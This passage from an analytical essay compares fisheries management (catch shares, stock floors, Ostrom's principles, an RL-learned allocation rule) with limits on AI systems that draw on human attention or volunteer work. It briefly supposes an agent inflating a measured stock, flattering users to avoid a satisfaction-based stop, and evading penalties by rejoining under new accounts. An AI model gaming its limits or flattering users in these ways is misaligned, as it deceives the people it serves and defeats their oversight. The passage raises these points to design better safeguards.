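Inaccurate counts were the most harmful single problem, and combined with the other two they made constant escapement dangerous. The best policy avoided extinction in every case. When counts are unreliable, it leaves more fish after a high count, because a high count is often an overestimate. The simulated manager used only the latest count, so a manager who also used earlier counts should do better.

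The counts also have to be independent of the harvest, because a fleet's catch rate can stay high while the stock shrinks, as it did for northern cod.

Scientists have found it easier to estimate a safe lower limit for the same cod than the ideal stock. Regular (2025), a government scientist who helped develop the cod assessment model, reports that estimates of the stock that supports the maximum sustainable yield differ by about a million tonnes, depending on which years' conditions the calculation uses. A limit set at 40 percent of that stock changes by about 260,000 tonnes under different assumptions about natural deaths. Canada's actual limit, the spawning stock that produces half the maximum number of young fish, changes by only 48,000 tonnes. Choosing half is subjective, but managers can at least tell roughly where the limit is.

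### Do shares in the catch prevent collapse?

If only the total catch is limited, each fisher still has a reason to race for the fish and to lobby for a higher limit. Under a catch share, each fisher, community or cooperative owns a fixed percentage of the total catch, so the share becomes more valuable if the stock grows.

In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10 percent of its previous record. By 2003, the collapsed fraction was about half as large among the 121 fisheries with catch shares as among the rest.

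Governments may have introduced shares mainly where fisheries were already healthier, and many of the 121 fisheries with shares were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello, Gaines and Lynham therefore matched these fisheries with others that caught similar species or were in the same ecosystems. Catch shares still lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 percentage points at first, and each further year with shares roughly offset the rise in that probability seen elsewhere. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, such as a government starting to enforce its catch limits when it introduces shares. Catches are also an imperfect measure of collapse, since the pond with a quota of 130 would have counted as healthy until its fish ran out.

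Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, used two other methods to separate the effect of property rights from governments' reasons for adopting them. They also found a lower risk of collapse under property rights, especially where the law protects ownership well and the fish regrow quickly. The stronger effect for fast-growing fish fits Clark's argument about slow-growing species.

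*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* (Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn, 2013) found that individual quotas made little overall difference to bottom-dwelling fish off western North America. Nearly all of these stocks already had annual catch limits, and boats caught on average only 57 percent of the allowed catch. Formal rules with a lower limit also had little overall effect, although stocks without them were more likely to exceed their target fishing rate. An enforced limit on total catch therefore probably matters more than who owns the shares.

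Catch shares also raise an objection about fairness. Governments often allocate them according to past catches, which rewards those who fished hardest and makes newcomers buy their way in, and a village can lose its fishery even when the shares protect the fish.

### Where stocks have recovered

Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, studied the stocks that scientists regularly assess, which supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their target levels. Regions with less-developed management fished about three times as hard and had half the abundance. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) reports that US stocks increased after a 1996 law required catch limits and rebuilding plans.

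Stocks vary widely around the average. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) calculated the average in ten reasonable ways, four of which showed no full recovery yet. Up to 48 percent of the assessed stocks were still below their biomass targets, compared with a peak of 57 percent in 2007. Fishing pressure had eased more clearly, with up to 40 percent of stocks fished too hard, down from 59 percent in 1989.

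The latest United Nations report rates 62.4 percent of fishery stocks as sustainable, and these supply 72.6 percent of landings because larger stocks tend to be better managed. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, puts the sustainable share at just over 91 percent for tuna stocks and 45.7 percent for the Mediterranean and Black Sea. In Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), the UN's fisheries director, Manuel Barange, says that valuable fish like tuna attract money for management, while the same effort would be "financially crippling" for low-value stocks.

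Countries that can afford surveys can usually afford enforcement too, so these comparisons don't show which matters more. Still, there is strong evidence that well-managed stocks can recover.

### Rules that users make themselves

Some communities have managed without either a government quota or private ownership. Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, and identified eight features common among those that lasted:

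- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offenses
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that accepts the users' right to organize
- for large resources, several layers of organization

These principles come from case studies, so it is hard to know which features caused the success. Laboratory games isolate some of these features. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) summarizes experiments in which people contributed more to a shared fund when they could talk, vote to exclude free riders or sign binding contracts. Without these options, contributions tended to collapse.

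Language-model agents can also talk and pass laws, with the mixed results described earlier. But monitoring and escalating penalties work only if others can recognize a repeat offender, and anyone running an AI agent can give it a new account.

### An allocation rule that a program learned

Koster and colleagues tested whether a central manager could sustain a shared pool when its users couldn't talk or punish each other. Groups of four people played online with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager divided units among the players, who chose how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent, up to the pool's maximum of 200, so the players had to return about 71 percent of what they received to keep the pool steady.

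Two simple allocation rules did badly. When the manager gave everyone equal shares, players could keep everything they received and rely on what others returned, and only 5 percent of groups still had all four players active in round 40. When the manager instead gave each player a share proportional to what they had returned in the previous round, 60 percent of groups lasted with at least one player, but none lasted with all four. Under this second rule, a player who returned nothing in a single round received nothing from then on and could never rejoin.

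The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people's play, then used reinforcement learning to train a manager on these simulated players. Its reward was the total the players kept over the game. With real people, 65 percent of its groups lasted, and just over half of those still had all four players. Players kept about 150 percent more in total than under the proportional rule.

The learned manager was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a large offer. The researchers copied this with a simple formula:

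player's allocation = w × equal share + (1 − w) × proportional share, where w = (pool/200)²²

The formula gives equal shares a weight of only about 10 percent when the pool holds 180 units, and about 32 percent when it holds 190. In a direct comparison, it did as well as the learned manager and shared the gains more equally. A retrained manager later earned slightly more, but players preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

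This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can help design a limit, even if people then use a simpler version. But the manager always had exact figures for the pool and for what each person had returned. The experiment also tested restraint in people, and AI agents might respond differently, particularly if they could rejoin under another name.

### Applying the limits to AI systems

Five kinds of limit could apply to an AI system that draws on people's attention, feedback or writing. Some have already been tried in some form.

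| Limit | What it would constrain | What someone must measure | Who could enforce it | Closest trials so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard floor | All use of the source once its stock is too low | The stock, by a method the agent can't influence | The developer or platform, outside the agent's control | curl's month without vulnerability reports |
| Long-run control group | Nothing directly, but it reveals slow damage | How groups with different histories behave | The company running the service | Google, LinkedIn, Pandora, Facebook |
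| Quotas for agents | What each sender may submit or take | The total the source can bear, and who sends what | The people or site on the receiving end | curl's cap of two unfinished changes per contributor |
| Exclusive access | Everyone except the owner | Who is using the source | The site, through technical barriers and contracts | Defensible rooms in the apple game |
| Penalty for reducing future options | Actions that leave less to choose from later | What the agent could still achieve afterwards | The developer, during training | Small simulated worlds |

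A hard floor on the stock works even if the agent is impatient, because software can block any further harvest. But an impatient agent will harvest down to the floor and stay there, so the floor needs a margin for bad luck and counting errors. The agent would also gain by making the stock look larger than it is. For example, an assistant that has to stop when user satisfaction drops has a reason to flatter its users.

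Long-run control groups have the best record, since Google cut its mobile ad load after using them. They suit a company that owns the service and can treat some users differently from others. On a public forum, everyone sees the same questions and depends on the same volunteers, so no group of users is unaffected by AI and can serve as a control.

If each agent gets its own quota, someone who runs a thousand copies could collect a thousand quotas, so the limit has to apply to the person or company running them. The quotas also have to be shares of a total. If a project's reviewers can check 20 reports a week, the project could divide 20 weekly places among senders, or sell them, and adjust the number when reviewers join or leave.

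Exclusive access worked in the apple game because apples, unlike people, can't object to how they are used. Volunteers can leave, and an owner with exclusive access to users' goodwill may find it easier to manipulate users than to serve them well. An owner could also shut out rivals who would have treated the source better. As with catch shares, whoever assigns the rights decides who benefits.

A penalty for reducing future options is attractive because the designer doesn't have to list every source worth protecting. The difficulty is choosing its size. In the slow pond, where r is 0.05, an agent with γ = 0.95 takes every fish. Suppose the designer now subtracts a small amount each year for every fish by which the stock falls short of 1,000. The escapement condition becomes f′(s*) = 1/(γ(1 + penalty)), which gives:

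| Yearly penalty per missing fish | Fish left |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 78 |
| 0.04 | 379 |
| 0.10 | 931 |
| 0.11 | 1,000 (no fishing) |

The useful range is narrow, and finding it requires knowing how fast the fish grow. A general penalty would also have to weigh fish against every other option the agent might lose.

### Goodwill has no agreed unit

All five limits depend on measuring the stock or the damage to it. Scientists may disagree about how many tonnes of cod there are, but they agree on the unit. Goodwill and willingness to contribute have no such unit. A radio service could count its listeners, the days they listen or the hours they listen per day. On Pandora, the first two fell, but hours per day barely fell.

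The choice of unit can decide whether a limit has been crossed. Suppose Stack Overflow had adopted the 10 percent threshold that Costello, Gaines and Lynham used for fisheries, measured relative to November 2022. By December 2025, the total number of questions had fallen to about 3 percent of its starting level, below the threshold. But advanced questions were still at about 12 percent, above it, by a rough estimate from Han and colleagues' sample. A developer who wanted to keep harvesting could argue for counting only advanced questions.

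The cap on AI accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because a regulator would first have to measure a community's general knowledge.

Canada's limit for cod suggests a more practical approach, checking whether the stock is still replacing itself. A forum could track how many newcomers become regular contributors and how many regulars leave, then set its floor at the size where it last gained as many regulars as it lost. Reviewers of code or bug reports could do the same. Like the cod scientists, though, they might learn where that level was only after numbers had fallen below it.
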